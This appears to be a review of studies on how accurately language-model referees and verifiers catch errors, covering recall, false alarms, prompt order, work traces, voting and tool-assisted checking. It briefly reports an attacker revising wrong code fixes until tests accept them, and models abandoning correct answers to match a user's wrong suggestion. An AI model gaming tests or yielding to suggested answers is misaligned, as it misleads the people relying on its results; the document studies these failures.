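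Kumaran and colleagues describe the tendency to accept as specific to the model's own answers in one place, and in another they attribute it to how hard the answer is to evaluate. Separating these explanations would require using only questions the model got wrong and showing it different wrong answers to each. On MNLI, the model rejected 45.3% of its own correct answers, which also counts against a general tendency to accept its own answers.

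*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied the same issue with 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, Sudoku and factual questions. It compared models checking their own solutions, solutions from other models in the same family, and solutions from models in other families.

Among the 21 post-trained models, those better at solving problems had lower recall on their own solutions and those of other models in the same family, but slightly higher recall on solutions from other families. Recall also fell as the checker's own solutions became more similar to the ones it was checking, as measured by comparing text embeddings. Lu and colleagues conclude that models are biased towards solutions that resemble their own.

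Another explanation needs no such bias. A strong model fails only on hard problems, so testing it on its own wrong solutions means testing it on problems it can't solve. Wrong solutions from weaker models include many to problems that the strong model finds easy. Its recall could therefore fall on its own solutions and rise on others' even if it didn't favor its own work. Models with similar solutions may also fail on the same problems. The study covers many more models than the trivia experiment, but its results are correlations across models, and it doesn't compare a model's own wrong solutions with other wrong solutions to the same problems.

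Some models also check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Errors that remain after such a check are probably ones the model has trouble noticing, so a second check by the same model would find fewer.

Their main measure, verifier gain, makes self-checking by strong models look worse for a further reason. It is the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. In terms of the base rate b, recall R and false-positive rate F:

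gain = (1 − b)(1 − F) / [(1 − b)(1 − F) + b(1 − R)] − (1 − b)

The gain can never exceed b, the share of solutions that are wrong. A perfect referee can add only 5 points if 95% of the solutions are correct, but 50 points if half are wrong. So a strong model gains less from checking its own solutions than from checking a weaker model's, even if it checks both equally well. The gain is useful for deciding whether a check is worthwhile, but it is a poor measure of bias.

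### Plausible errors and difficult problems

The trivia experiment gives much clearer evidence about the effect of plausibility. It used the same questions, model and prompt for all three kinds of substitute, changing only the wrong answer. Recall rose from 69% for plausible answers to 98% for unrelated ones. The hardware benchmark compared natural and planted errors in the same designs, and reviewers also missed more of the natural ones.

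The plausibility of the wrong answers can explain why two tests of the same referee give different recall. It can't explain why reviewers reject correct answers, because the false positive rate depends only on the correct answers.

Difficulty affects both rates. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers that rejected 0.6% of correct answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest quarter. Its recall fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger. A referee that can't solve a problem may therefore reject a correct answer it doesn't understand or accept a wrong one that looks convincing. These comparisons use the same verifier throughout, but answers to hard and easy problems can differ in other ways, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of the verifier's ability to solve the problem.

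Lu and colleagues also found that models judged solutions more accurately on problem sets that models solved more often. The ratio of judging accuracy to solving accuracy was higher for two sets of school mathematics problems, a set of logic problems and Sudoku than for the other five sets. A referee can check a completed Sudoku grid by applying the rules to each row, column and box, without finding the solution itself, but it usually has to know the fact to check a trivia answer. This may partly explain why checking improved results more in mathematics and logic than on factual questions.

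### When the referee has a reference answer

Referees that have a reference answer differ in whether they accept too much or reject too much. Programs that compare a final answer with a stored one mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct, so the precision of the rejections was 61.5%. They report a false positive rate of 42% to 65% for such programs on general-science questions, far higher than in mathematics.

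Programs that run code against tests tend instead to accept too much, because the tests may not cover the case that fails. The survey describes an attacker that repeatedly revised wrong software fixes to make them pass. It succeeded on 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Because the attacker revised the fixes to get them accepted, this figure does not measure recall on ordinary errors.

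Language models that compare an answer with a reference can also accept answers with no content. When researchers submitted single symbols or generic opening phrases as answers, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. Their recall on these empty answers was therefore 19.4%, 85.4% and 94.0%.

Comparing these results can't show how much the reference contributes, because the checkers and answers also differ. In the test on internet standards, only the reference material changed, so its effect can be measured. A correct record reduced false alarms on decoys, and an incomplete one lowered recall.

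## How do the prompt and the material shown change a referee's errors?

A prompt that makes a referee catch more errors may have improved its ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, or may only have made it more likely to flag both. Two measures from signal detection theory, d′ for discrimination and c for the criterion, can often distinguish these cases. Suppose one referee has 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate, and another has 97% recall and a 25% false positive rate. Both have a d′ of about 2.56, but c is 0 for the first and about −0.60 for the second, so the second catches more errors because it flags more answers, not because it discriminates better.

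Because z turns a rate into a number of standard deviations, we can use it to find each referee's threshold, the level of suspicion above which it flags an answer. The first referee flags 10% of correct answers, so its threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the average suspicion for correct answers. It flags 90% of wrong answers, so the threshold is also 1.28 standard deviations below the average for wrong ones. The distance between the two averages, d′, is therefore 2.56. The second referee's threshold is 0.67 above the average for correct answers and 1.88 below the average for wrong ones, so its d′ is also about 2.56.

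The two referees discriminate equally well, but the second flags more readily, with a criterion c of −0.60 against 0 for the first. If 5% of answers are wrong, 32% of the first referee's flags are right but only 17% of the second's. Better discrimination can reduce both misses and false alarms, as happened when Ulesov and colleagues added a list of flaws to their backtest prompt.

d′ and c become unreliable when recall is close to 100%, because z(100%) is infinite. Researchers usually correct for this by adding half a flag to the number of flags and one to the number of answers, but the result then depends heavily on the size of the test. A referee that flags all of 100 wrong answers gets a z(recall) of 2.58, and one that flags all of 1,000 gets 3.29. If the first referee missed a single answer, its z(recall) would fall to 2.17. If recall is 100% before and after a prompt change, only the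 FPR can change, so d′ and c always change together and we can't tell which property the prompt affected.

### Giving the reason before the verdict

In the main test of *RTLReviewBench*, each reviewer filled in a form that put the verdict before a short reason. A language model writes its response in order, so the reason couldn't influence the verdict. In 15 responses, the reviewer's explanation contradicted its verdict. Gemma 4 31B, for example, called a module correct and then explained that the module computed the wrong logical function.

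The paper also tested a prompt that moved the reason before the verdict and told the reviewer to trace the module's signals and timing step by step. With this prompt, all 15 contradictory responses became correct verdicts. The paper then tested each change alone on the three models that had gained most from the combination.

Putting the reason before the verdict, with no instruction to trace, raised accuracy by an average of 7.9 points, and the gain was statistically significant for all three models. The tracing instruction alone, with the verdict still first, roughly tripled response length but lowered accuracy by an average of 1.3 points. Both changes together raised accuracy by 13.2 points, so tracing helped only when the model did it before giving its verdict. In the table, d′ and c come from the published error rates.

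| Model | Order of the response | Recall | FPR | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Verdict first | 98.2% | 58.8% | 1.89 | −1.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Reason first | 89.5% | 33.3% | 1.68 | −0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 | Reason first, with tracing | 91.2% | 19.3% | 2.22 | −0.24 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Verdict first | 97.4% | 53.5% | 1.85 | −1.01 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Reason first | 86.8% | 23.7% | 1.84 | −0.20 |
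| GPT-4.1 mini | Reason first, with tracing | 86.0% | 18.4% | 1.98 | −0.09 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Verdict first | 96.5% | 38.6% | 2.10 | −0.76 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Reason first | 97.4% | 27.2% | 2.54 | −0.67 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Reason first, with tracing | 96.5% | 15.8% | 2.81 | −0.40 |

For the two GPT-4.1 models, the change of order mainly raised the criterion for flagging a module. They had far fewer false alarms but missed more faulty modules (12 instead of 2 for GPT-4.1, and 15 instead of 3 for GPT-4.1 mini). Gemma 4 had fewer false alarms and about the same recall, so its discrimination probably improved, but the evidence is weak because its recall is based on three or four missed modules.

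Accuracy rose in all three cases because half the modules in the test were correct and the models had been rejecting so many of them. The benefit is larger where correct answers are more common. If 5% of modules were faulty, GPT-4.1's precision would rise from 8% to about 20% with both changes. A team that cares mainly about missed faults might still prefer the original form.

We shouldn't expect gains this large from most current models. For the nine reviewers left out of the follow-up, the combined prompt raised accuracy by only about one point on average, and Claude Haiku 5.5 stayed at 97.4%. Most of the nine already reasoned at length before answering. Llama 3.3 70B gained less than a point because its recall fell from 74% to 64% while its FPR fell from 41% to 29%. Its d′ rose only from 0.86 to 0.91, so almost all of that change came from a stricter criterion for flagging answers.

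### Describing how the work was done

An AI system may attach a work trace to its answer, a description of its work that lists the sources it consulted and the checks it made. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Accuracy* that work traces made some referees reject more correct work.

The test used 19 requests for a restaurant that met several criteria, such as a low price, good food and good service. The referee saw the candidate restaurants, excerpts from customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation. Each request had one recommendation that met every criterion and one that failed exactly one, and the excerpts always included the review that revealed the fault. In one request for a French restaurant in Nashville, the wrong recommendation was too expensive, and a reviewer complained about an $80 meal for two.

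The researchers changed only the work trace and kept the recommendation and reviews the same. One version had no trace, and another had a four-step summary. A detailed version went through the criteria one by one and stated that the recommendation met each of them. The last version added that the assistant had rechecked one criterion, which was the one the recommendation failed when it was wrong. The researchers filled in these traces from templates, so the traces were not evidence that anyone had checked anything.

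Across five referees, the false positive rate rose from 39% with no trace to 50% with a summary of the trace and 60% with either longer version. Recall stayed at 99% to 100%, and in 98% of catches the referee named the criterion that the restaurant failed.

These figures come from a condition where the excerpts did not identify the restaurant they described. In a second condition, each excerpt had a label naming the restaurant. The table shows the FPR of the three referees that reacted most to the trace.

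| Referee | No trace, no labels | Fullest trace, no labels | No trace, labels | Fullest trace, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

Labels removed many false alarms, but showing the referee the trace still added some. Without labels, about 60% of the reasons given for false alarms were that the referee couldn't tell which restaurant an excerpt described. With labels, this reason disappeared. In about half of the remaining false alarms, the referee rejected a restaurant because no review confirmed one of the criteria. Claims in the trace that every criterion was verified may lead the referee to look for proof of each one. Chen and colleagues attribute the added false alarms to these claims rather than to the trace's length, but they did not test a long trace without them.

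The other two referees, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, changed less. Their FPRs without labels rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. The paper treats both as unaffected, but with only 19 requests, the confidence intervals for their trends overlap the one for Gemma 3 27B.

The researchers interpret the extra false alarms as a shift in the criterion, because the pooled c fell from −0.94 to about −1.6 while d′ stayed between 2.25 and 2.68. But with recall this close to 100%, the data can barely distinguish a criterion shift from a change in discrimination. The steady d′ depends on about four errors that the referees missed when they were shown no trace. For Qwen3-Next 80B, the published rates imply that recall was 100% both with no trace and with the fullest one, and that d′ fell from about 2.2 to about 0.7. That could mean worse discrimination, or only that recall had no room to rise. The labels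 probably improved discrimination, since they gave the referee information it needed, but this is hard to confirm with recall so near its ceiling.

Whichever property changed, the extra rejections were a serious drawback. In a test with equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations, Chen and colleagues calculate that the detailed trace is worth including only if a miss is at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If 5% of recommendations were wrong, the same error rates would raise that ratio to about 285.

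Qwen3-Next 80B, the worst-affected referee, reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it rejected correct work and 94.9 when it accepted it, so its confidence would not have identified its false alarms. Gemma 3 27B's confidence was more informative, averaging 75.6 when it rejected correct work and 91.3 when it accepted it.

### Supplying a final answer

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowing the correct answer makes a referee better at checking reasoning. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 difficult physics questions. Of these, 130 were correct throughout, 83 reached a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error in the reasoning. Eight referees had to decide whether a solution contained an error and, if so, name the first wrong step.

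In the blind condition, the referees saw only the question and the solution. In the certified condition, they also saw the reference answer, which the prompt described as known to be correct. The prompt warned them that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a false step.

Average recall rose from 61.9% in the blind condition to 83.6% in the certified one, and average FPR fell from 34.5% to 24.3%, so discrimination improved on the test as a whole. Recall rose by 29.9 points on solutions with a wrong final answer, but it changed by −8.3 points (95% interval −19.6 to 3.0) on the 24 with a right answer and faulty reasoning. Across all solutions with a correct final answer, the referees mostly became more willing to accept, and balanced accuracy rose only from 58.6% to 59.7%.

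The referees could have made most of these gains by comparing final answers. A program that only compared final answers would have caught all 83 wrong answers, missed all 24 solutions with hidden errors, and raised no false alarms. Its balanced accuracy would have been 88.8%, above the 79.6% average for referees given the certified answer. The referees also improved less at locating errors than at detecting them, identifying the first wrong step in 26.1% of faulty solutions when blind and 37.9% with the certified answer.

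The 24 solutions are too few to show that certifying an answer makes referees worse at checking the reasoning. Most of the errors in them were minor, and only two undermined the argument for the answer. Clearer evidence comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers left the solutions unchanged and gave seven of the referees a false certificate.

For 50 clean solutions, the researchers replaced the correct reference answer with a wrong one that another model had given to the same question. The referees' false positive rate rose by 58.0 percentage points (95% interval 45.1 to 69.9). The prompt described the wrong answer as known to be correct, so a referee had reason to suspect the solution. But in 165 of the 199 new false alarms (82.9%), the referee blamed a step in the middle of the solution that the researchers had labelled correct. A person reading such a flag would see a specific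 objection to the physics and might not realise that it came from a wrong reference answer.

For 82 solutions with a wrong final answer, referees saw a false certificate stating that the answer was correct. Their recall was 65.9 points lower than with the true certificate and 38.9 points lower than with no reference answer. In 177 cases, a referee had named the exact faulty step when blind. The referee accepted the solution in 98 of these cases after seeing the false certificate, but in only 2 after seeing the true one.

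Recall on these solutions also fell for the better referees, from 84.1% when blind to 26.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 83.3% to 19.2% for Claude Fable 5. A wrong certificate therefore causes both more false alarms on correct solutions and more missed errors in wrong ones, which a shift in criterion alone would not do.

Wrong reference answers also occur by accident. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions from the published collection they used and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or physically defective. A team that uses another model's answer as the reference takes the same risk, particularly if it presents the answer as reliable. Presenting the true answer as an unverified suggestion raised average balanced accuracy from 63.7% to 71.2%, less than certifying it did. Yeadon and colleagues did not test wrong answers presented this way.

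### Earlier audits in the same conversation

A referee that checks many answers in one conversation can see its earlier work. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, tested three open models on solutions from ProcessBench, the set of worked mathematics problems. They put a completed exchange before each solution, in which the model had audited and repaired a solution to a different problem. For comparison, they used an exchange of the same length about a task other than auditing.

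The new request was identical in every condition, so a change in its wording or format can't explain the results. The researchers repeated the test with five versions of the audit instruction. In all 15 combinations of model and wording, the false positive rate was lower after the audit and repair than after the unrelated exchange, by 2.8 to 11.5 points.

The table compares a request with no earlier exchange to one that follows the model's own audit and repair. Both use the main wording, and d′ and c are calculated from the published rates.

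| Model | Recall | FPR | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.8% → 90.5% | 18.5% → 15.7% | 2.23 → 2.32 | −0.22 → −0.15 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 90.1% → 88.5% | 23.2% → 19.7% | 2.02 → 2.05 | −0.28 → −0.17 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 96.9% → 95.7% | 69.1% → 62.6% | 1.37 → 1.40 | −1.18 → −1.02 |

This is the clearest case of a shift in the criterion, because recall was far enough below 100% to have room to fall, and it fell. After correction for multiple comparisons, the change in c was significant in 13 of the 15 combinations and the change in d′ in none. But the test for d′ was only half as sensitive, and the estimated change in d′ was positive in 13 cases, so a small improvement in discrimination remains possible.

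The shift helped here because the models had been flagging too much. One of the researchers examined 50 of Ministral's false alarms and judged 41 of them simply wrong. The same shift would worsen a referee that already misses too many errors.

The researchers could not identify a single cause. On Ministral, an earlier audit that found an error lowered the false positive rate by 4.1 to 5.9 points more than an ordinary earlier exchange did. This contradicts the idea that the model was just continuing in the tone of the conversation, because such an audit should then have made it flag more answers. On the two Qwen models, the evidence for a further effect was weak or absent.

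The direction also depends on the model. Before the main test, the researchers selected models whose FPR responded to explicit changes in the instructions. A strong instruction to be lenient lowered Ministral's FPR by 13.9 points, and an instruction to be strict raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's by 12.3 points. The FPR of two Gemma 4 models did not respond, so the researchers left them out of the main analysis. The earlier audit raised the FPR of one of these two by 1.6 points.

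All these runs had reasoning switched off. With reasoning on and no earlier exchange, the FPRs of the two Qwen models fell to about 6%. The earlier audit still lowered FPRs by 1.3 and 1.1 points compared with the unrelated exchange, about the same proportion as with reasoning off.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri also tried prompts stating that the referee or another model would later repair the solution. These had a different effect from showing the referee a past repair. Wherever they significantly changed the Qwen models' discrimination, they made it worse.

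### What blind auditing withholds

In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) designed an auditing procedure that withholds the correct answer from the auditor. The auditor reads another model's working and judges only whether the steps support the conclusion. It scores the logic, the evidence for each claim, the treatment of alternative explanations, and whether the evidence suits the type of causal question. For instance, a correlation alone doesn't show what would happen if somebody intervened.

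They withhold the answer mainly because a deployable auditor can't rely on having it. The physics experiment gives another reason, since referees given the answer often judged the reasoning by whether its conclusion matched.

In one test, a user suggested a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem. Llama 3.3 70B correctly worked out that 20 + 25 = 45 but then gave the total as 50 to match the user's suggestion. The auditor could detect that the total contradicted the working without determining which number was right. When it pointed out the contradiction, Llama changed its answer to 45. Over 500 problems, the wrong suggestions lowered Llama's accuracy from 96.2% to 90.2%, and the audit raised it to 96.6%.

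These figures describe the answering model after it has read the critique, so they don't give the auditor's FPR. *RAudit* does report a "paranoia rate", the share of correct answers that the answering model abandons after an audit, but this doesn't count false alarms that the model ignores. On causal questions, the rate was 21% to 32% across the five models tested, and GPT-4o was slightly less accurate after the audit than before. The five models, which include GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, and newer ones may respond differently.

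A blind auditor has little evidence of an error when the reasoning is consistent but wrong. Chang and Geng found 51 causal cases in which no version of the audit led any of the models to the right answer. The models had written well-structured arguments for the wrong conclusion, so checking whether the steps supported it did not help.

The auditor could also see the user's wrong suggestion, since only the correct answer was hidden from it. In another example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that some property fees exceeded a budget by $9,500. The researchers had told the auditor to be polite, and it mentioned the user's figure of $11,403 and asked whether the model had missed a setup fee. The problem contained no such fee, but the model added one and changed its correct answer to $11,403.

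## Which additional checks make a referee more precise?

Instead of rewording the prompt, a team can add another check. It can run the referee again, ask a different model, look up evidence or run a program. At a base rate of 5%, a referee with 90% recall and a 10% FPR flags 45 wrong answers and 95 correct ones in every 1,000. Suppose a second checker rereads those 140 answers. If it confirms 90% of the flags on wrong answers but only 20% of the false alarms, about 40 correct flags and 19 false ones remain, and precision rises from 32% to 68%. In odds:

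odds after the second check = odds before × R₂ / F₂

Here R₂ is the share of correct flags that the second checker confirms, and F₂ is the share of false alarms that it confirms. Testers have to measure both on answers the referee has already flagged. A checker that rarely flags ordinary correct answers may still confirm most of the referee's false alarms if the two make the same mistakes.

### Votes and shared errors

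In a majority vote, three referees flag an answer if at least two of them flag it. If each has an FPR of 10% and their errors are independent, the FPR of the vote is:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

The first term is the chance that exactly two referees flag a correct answer, and the second is the chance that all three do. If the referees always give the same verdict, the vote has the same FPR as a single referee, 10%. This table assumes that each referee also has 90% recall and that 5% of answers are wrong:

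| Rule | Recall | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One referee | 90% | 10% | 32% |
| Any of three independent referees flags | 99.9% | 27.1% | 16% |
| At least two of three independent referees flag | 97.2% | 2.8% | 65% |
| All three independent referees flag | 72.9% | 0.1% | 97% |
| Any of these rules, if the referees always agree | 90% | 10% | 32% |

Real referees usually share some errors. Suppose three referees all flag the same 5% of correct answers, perhaps because they misapply the same rule, and their other false alarms are independent. If each has an FPR of 10% overall, a majority vote lowers the FPR only to 5.8%. Adding more referees that share the error can't bring it below 5%.

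Voting can make a bad referee worse. GPT-4.1 rejected 58.8% of correct hardware modules, and three independent referees with that error rate would reject 63% of them by majority vote.

Repeated samples of one model usually agree. In the repeated runs of *RTLReviewBench*, 93% to 94% of modules got the same verdict all five times, so a majority vote could differ from a single sample only on the other 6% to 7%. Voting lowered accuracy by 0 to 1.3 points and took five times as many calls. The paper's main text doesn't report separate recall and FPR for the votes.

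Votes among models from different companies did slightly better in the same test. A majority vote of three such models, chosen by cross-validation, was right on 97.4% of modules, the same as the best single model. The best trio chosen in hindsight reached 98.2%, two more modules out of 228.

If Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and gpt-oss-120b made independent errors, their published error rates imply that a majority vote of the three would be right on 99.4% of modules, or make about one error in 228 modules. No trio made fewer than four errors, so these three models probably make some of the same ones. One of the four errors is on the module with the mismatched specification, which all 12 reviewers rejected. The comparison is only suggestive because there are so few errors.

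### A second model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a model from another company finds errors that a model misses when it reviews its own work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, and Song's procedure planted five errors in each. Claude then reviewed them in fresh sessions, as did GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

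One Claude review found 56 of the 150 planted errors. A second Claude review brought the total to 64 (42.7%), while a GPT-5.4 review brought it to 85 (56.7%). The 14-point difference has a 95% interval of 6.7 to 22.0 points.

GPT-5.4 may simply be a better reviewer, since it found 64 errors by itself. On the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a gain of 4.1 percentage points with an interval of −2.1 to 10.3. The study therefore doesn't establish that using a different model helps more than using a better one. Reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash, also a different model, found fewer errors on average than Claude's, 20.0% against 27.1%.

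The two models' misses overlapped too. If their detections had been independent, the mixed pair would have found about 96 errors instead of 85. A third reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found only two more.

Some of the 14-point gain may come from how the reviews were scored. A program matched each finding to the planted errors partly by Korean keywords, and 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the first run were in English. Song also could not check Claude's reviews against the raw output, because a Claude session had transcribed them. Song recorded the number of review calls but not their full cost.

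These results measure recall, not precision. An error counted as caught if either review found it (the "any referee flags" rule), so a team using the pair would also receive the false alarms from both. Every piece contained planted errors, so the test had no clean arm from which to calculate an FPR.

The reviewers from other companies produced 1,995 findings that matched no planted error, or almost four per review. Song counts all of them as false positives, although some may be real defects. In 187 cases (9.4%), the reviewer based the finding on its own knowledge rather than on a defect in the work. In 136 of these, it claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist. Outdated training data could explain this, as it could for the citation checkers that flagged recent papers as fabricated. Song sorted the findings by keyword and did not validate the result, so the category counts are rough.

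Claude did worse when asked to review a piece again in the same conversation than in a fresh session. When Song told it to look for things it had missed in its first review, its second review found 22.7% of the planted errors, and 21.0% of its findings matched a planted error. In a fresh session, it found 27.1% of the planted errors, and 31.5% of its findings matched one.

Song also reanalysed older verdicts from ReaLMistake, a benchmark with 649 wrong responses and 251 correct ones. Using Claude 3 Opus for the second review, instead of the model that wrote the response, changed recall by only 0.5 points (−1.2 to 2.2). Recall rose on GPT-4's responses and fell on Llama 2 70B's, and the FPR moved in the same direction each time. The second model may therefore have changed how readily the pair flagged responses, without making it better at telling wrong responses from correct ones.

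### Panels that miss the same errors

*JuryProbe* measured shared errors directly. Its panel of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B judged short factual claims without sources. The researchers had corrupted half the claims by changing a number or a name. One corrupted claim gave the release date of the film *Pacific Rim* as July 14, 2013, instead of July 12, and all three judges accepted it.

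If the judges had missed errors independently, all three would have accepted about 5% of the claims with a changed number. All three accepted 15.9%, or 3.13 times as many. For changed names, all three accepted 3.1%, or 18.13 times as many as expected. This second ratio is larger mainly because the expected rate was only about 0.2%. These figures cover only the errors that GPT-4o could detect, so undetectable errors don't explain why the judges missed the same ones. Some errors may still be harder than others for every judge.

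The average correlation between two judges' misses was 0.40 for numbers and 0.37 for names. By the formula for repeated items, three judges with a correlation of 0.40 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

Larger judges didn't solve the problem. A panel of Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B unanimously accepted 21 of 190 false scientific claims, while the panel of smaller models unanimously accepted 10. According to Song, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that the errors of larger and more accurate models are more highly correlated. None of the models in these panels is current, so newer panels may share more or fewer errors.

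### Sending claims to sources

Shared misses are hard to notice because the judges all agree. *JuryProbe* uses a labelled test to find out whether a panel shares misses. If the panel does, *JuryProbe* asks the same judges to check every majority-accepted claim again with a trusted source, and leaves majority-rejected claims as they are.

The researchers compared this rule with several others on sets of 300 claims, half of them with a changed number. The last column shows the precision each rule would have if 5% of claims were false.

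| Claims sent to sources | Recall | FPR | Sources needed | Precision at 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 41.9% | 0 | 7% |
| Those the majority accepts | 100% | 41.9% | 151 | 11% |
| Those the judges disagree on | 79.9% | 23.8% | 140 | 15% |
| A random selection | 78.8% | 20.8% | 151 | 17% |
| All | 100% | 0% | 300 | 100% |

Checking the panel's accepted claims against sources caught every error but left the false positive rate at 41.9%, because correct claims that the panel had rejected were not checked. For changed names, recall rose from 88.1% to 100% and the false positive rate stayed at 36.1%. Checking a random selection of claims gave better precision, because the selection included some of the false alarms.

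A team that wants fewer false alarms should check the flagged claims against sources instead. The researchers did not test this rule, but the panel classified every claim correctly when it had sources, so checking only the flagged claims would have reduced the FPR to zero and left recall at 57.3%. This would have required about 149 sources, almost as many as checking the accepted claims.

The perfect results with sources are a best case, because most of the corrupted claims differ from the source by one number or name and the judges only had to detect the mismatch. With no false alarms on 300 clean claims, the data are also compatible with an FPR as high as 1.3%, at which precision would be about 80%.

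The judges' calls cost only about a thousandth of a cent per claim. The main cost is finding a trustworthy source, and replacing the trusted sources with a simple keyword search sharply increased false positives. On scientific claims, the panel without sources had 78.9% recall and a 40.5% false positive rate (FPR). Checking the claims it accepted against the top search result raised recall to 98.4% but also raised the FPR to 70.5%. For false claims, that result contained relevant evidence only 30% of the time. When the judges had the full abstract of the right paper instead, recall was also 98.4%, but the FPR was 49.5%. The judges apparently treated irrelevant text as a reason to reject many true claims.

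Sources can also make a panel miss errors that it would otherwise catch. This happened in the control test whose original miss rate of 0% came from the answer key. Each corrupted claim contained an added contradiction, such as faulty arithmetic or an impossible order of dates. The panel missed 1.3% of these claims without sources, but its corrected miss rate was 13.8% when every claim had a source. The sources still removed all the false alarms, lowering the FPR from 44.8% to 0%.

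### When a missing record counts as proof

Citation checkers have a similar problem with incomplete evidence. Kim and colleagues allowed language models up to five database lookups per reference. GPT-5.1's recall rose from 83.7% to 96.7%, but its false positive rate also rose, from 41.1% to 47.8%. With access to the lookup program bibtex-updater, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 99.0% recall, but its false positive rate more than tripled, from 12.7% to 43.1%.

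The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it. Suppose each of three databases is missing 15% of genuine papers, independently of the others. Flagging a paper when any database lacks it would flag 39% of genuine papers, compared with 0.3% if all three had to lack it. Real databases often lack the same papers, especially recent ones, so the improvement would be smaller. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if all the databases lack it or its details conflict with a record. A recalculation using three of the databases confirmed that this works better.

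They also arranged the same tools into a two-stage check. First, bibtex-updater examines every reference and returns "verified", "hallucinated" or "uncertain". Only the uncertain references then go to a language model, which can make its own lookups. Any reference that neither stage resolves counts as false.

With GPT-5.1 as the model, we can compare four arrangements. The second FPR column comes from a separate set of entries.

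| Arrangement | Recall | FPR | FPR, second set | Precision at 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 alone | 83.7% | 41.1% | 48.0% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 may call the program | 98.0% | 47.0% | 35.6% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 always receives the program's output | 84.3% | 14.4% | 25.6% | 11% |
| The program decides and GPT-5.1 sees uncertain cases | 97.4% | 3.9% | 5.8% | 34% |

Letting GPT-5.1 call the program raised recall but barely improved precision. Precision improved much more when the model could not overrule the program on references the program could settle. The two-stage check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better, with 0.990 recall and a false positive rate of 0.037. At a 2% base rate, 35% of its flags would be right.

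These results are an upper bound too, since Kim and colleagues designed the benchmark alongside bibtex-updater and some of its tests mirror the program's steps. The program may do worse on errors its developers didn't have in mind. The effect of the arrangement is more credible than the exact error rates, but it still needs to be tested with an independent program. The paper's main text doesn't give the price of each arrangement. The two-stage check should need fewer model calls, since bibtex-updater on its own leaves only about 14% of references undecided.

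### Checking loan agreements with a solver

In some fields, a program can calculate the right answer once somebody has translated the rules into a formal language. *FormaFin* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) did this for loan covenants, which are financial conditions a borrower has to meet, such as keeping its debt to no more than three times its earnings. A lender regularly has to work out whether the borrower complies, how far its earnings could fall before it breaks the covenant, and how much more it could borrow.

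Hall and Eiers trained small language models to translate each covenant into a logical formula. A solver, a program that reasons about such formulas, then calculates the answers from the company's figures. The referee flags another model's analysis if it doesn't match the solver's answers. The small models translate each covenant only once, and the solver can reuse the formula when new figures arrive.

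They tested the referee on 2,527 questions about 143 covenants from US companies. Precision here uses each model's actual error rate on the test.

| Model being checked | Answers wrong | Recall | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75.9% | 99.7% | 5.3% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.0% | 99.0% | 5.5% | 84% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15.2% | 99.1% | 4.5% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.0% | 95.6% | 5.7% | 34% |

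Across the seven models checked, recall ranged from 95.6% to 99.7% and the FPR from 4.3% to 5.7%. The FPR varies little because most false alarms come from the referee's own formula, whichever model wrote the analysis. If the formula gives the wrong result, the referee flags every correct answer to that question. The formulas answered 94.8% of questions correctly, which is consistent with an FPR of about 5%. Even at that rate, about two-thirds of the flags on Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be false alarms, because the model was rarely wrong.

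To find the bad formulas, Hall and Eiers trained a second translator and had the solver check whether the two translators' formulas always give the same result. The formulas matched for 132 of the 143 covenants (92%). On those covenants, the false positive rate fell to at most 0.8%, while recall stayed between 94.4% and 99.7%. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 still got 3% of these questions wrong, at least 78% of the flags on its answers would be right. An analyst would have to handle the other 11 covenants.

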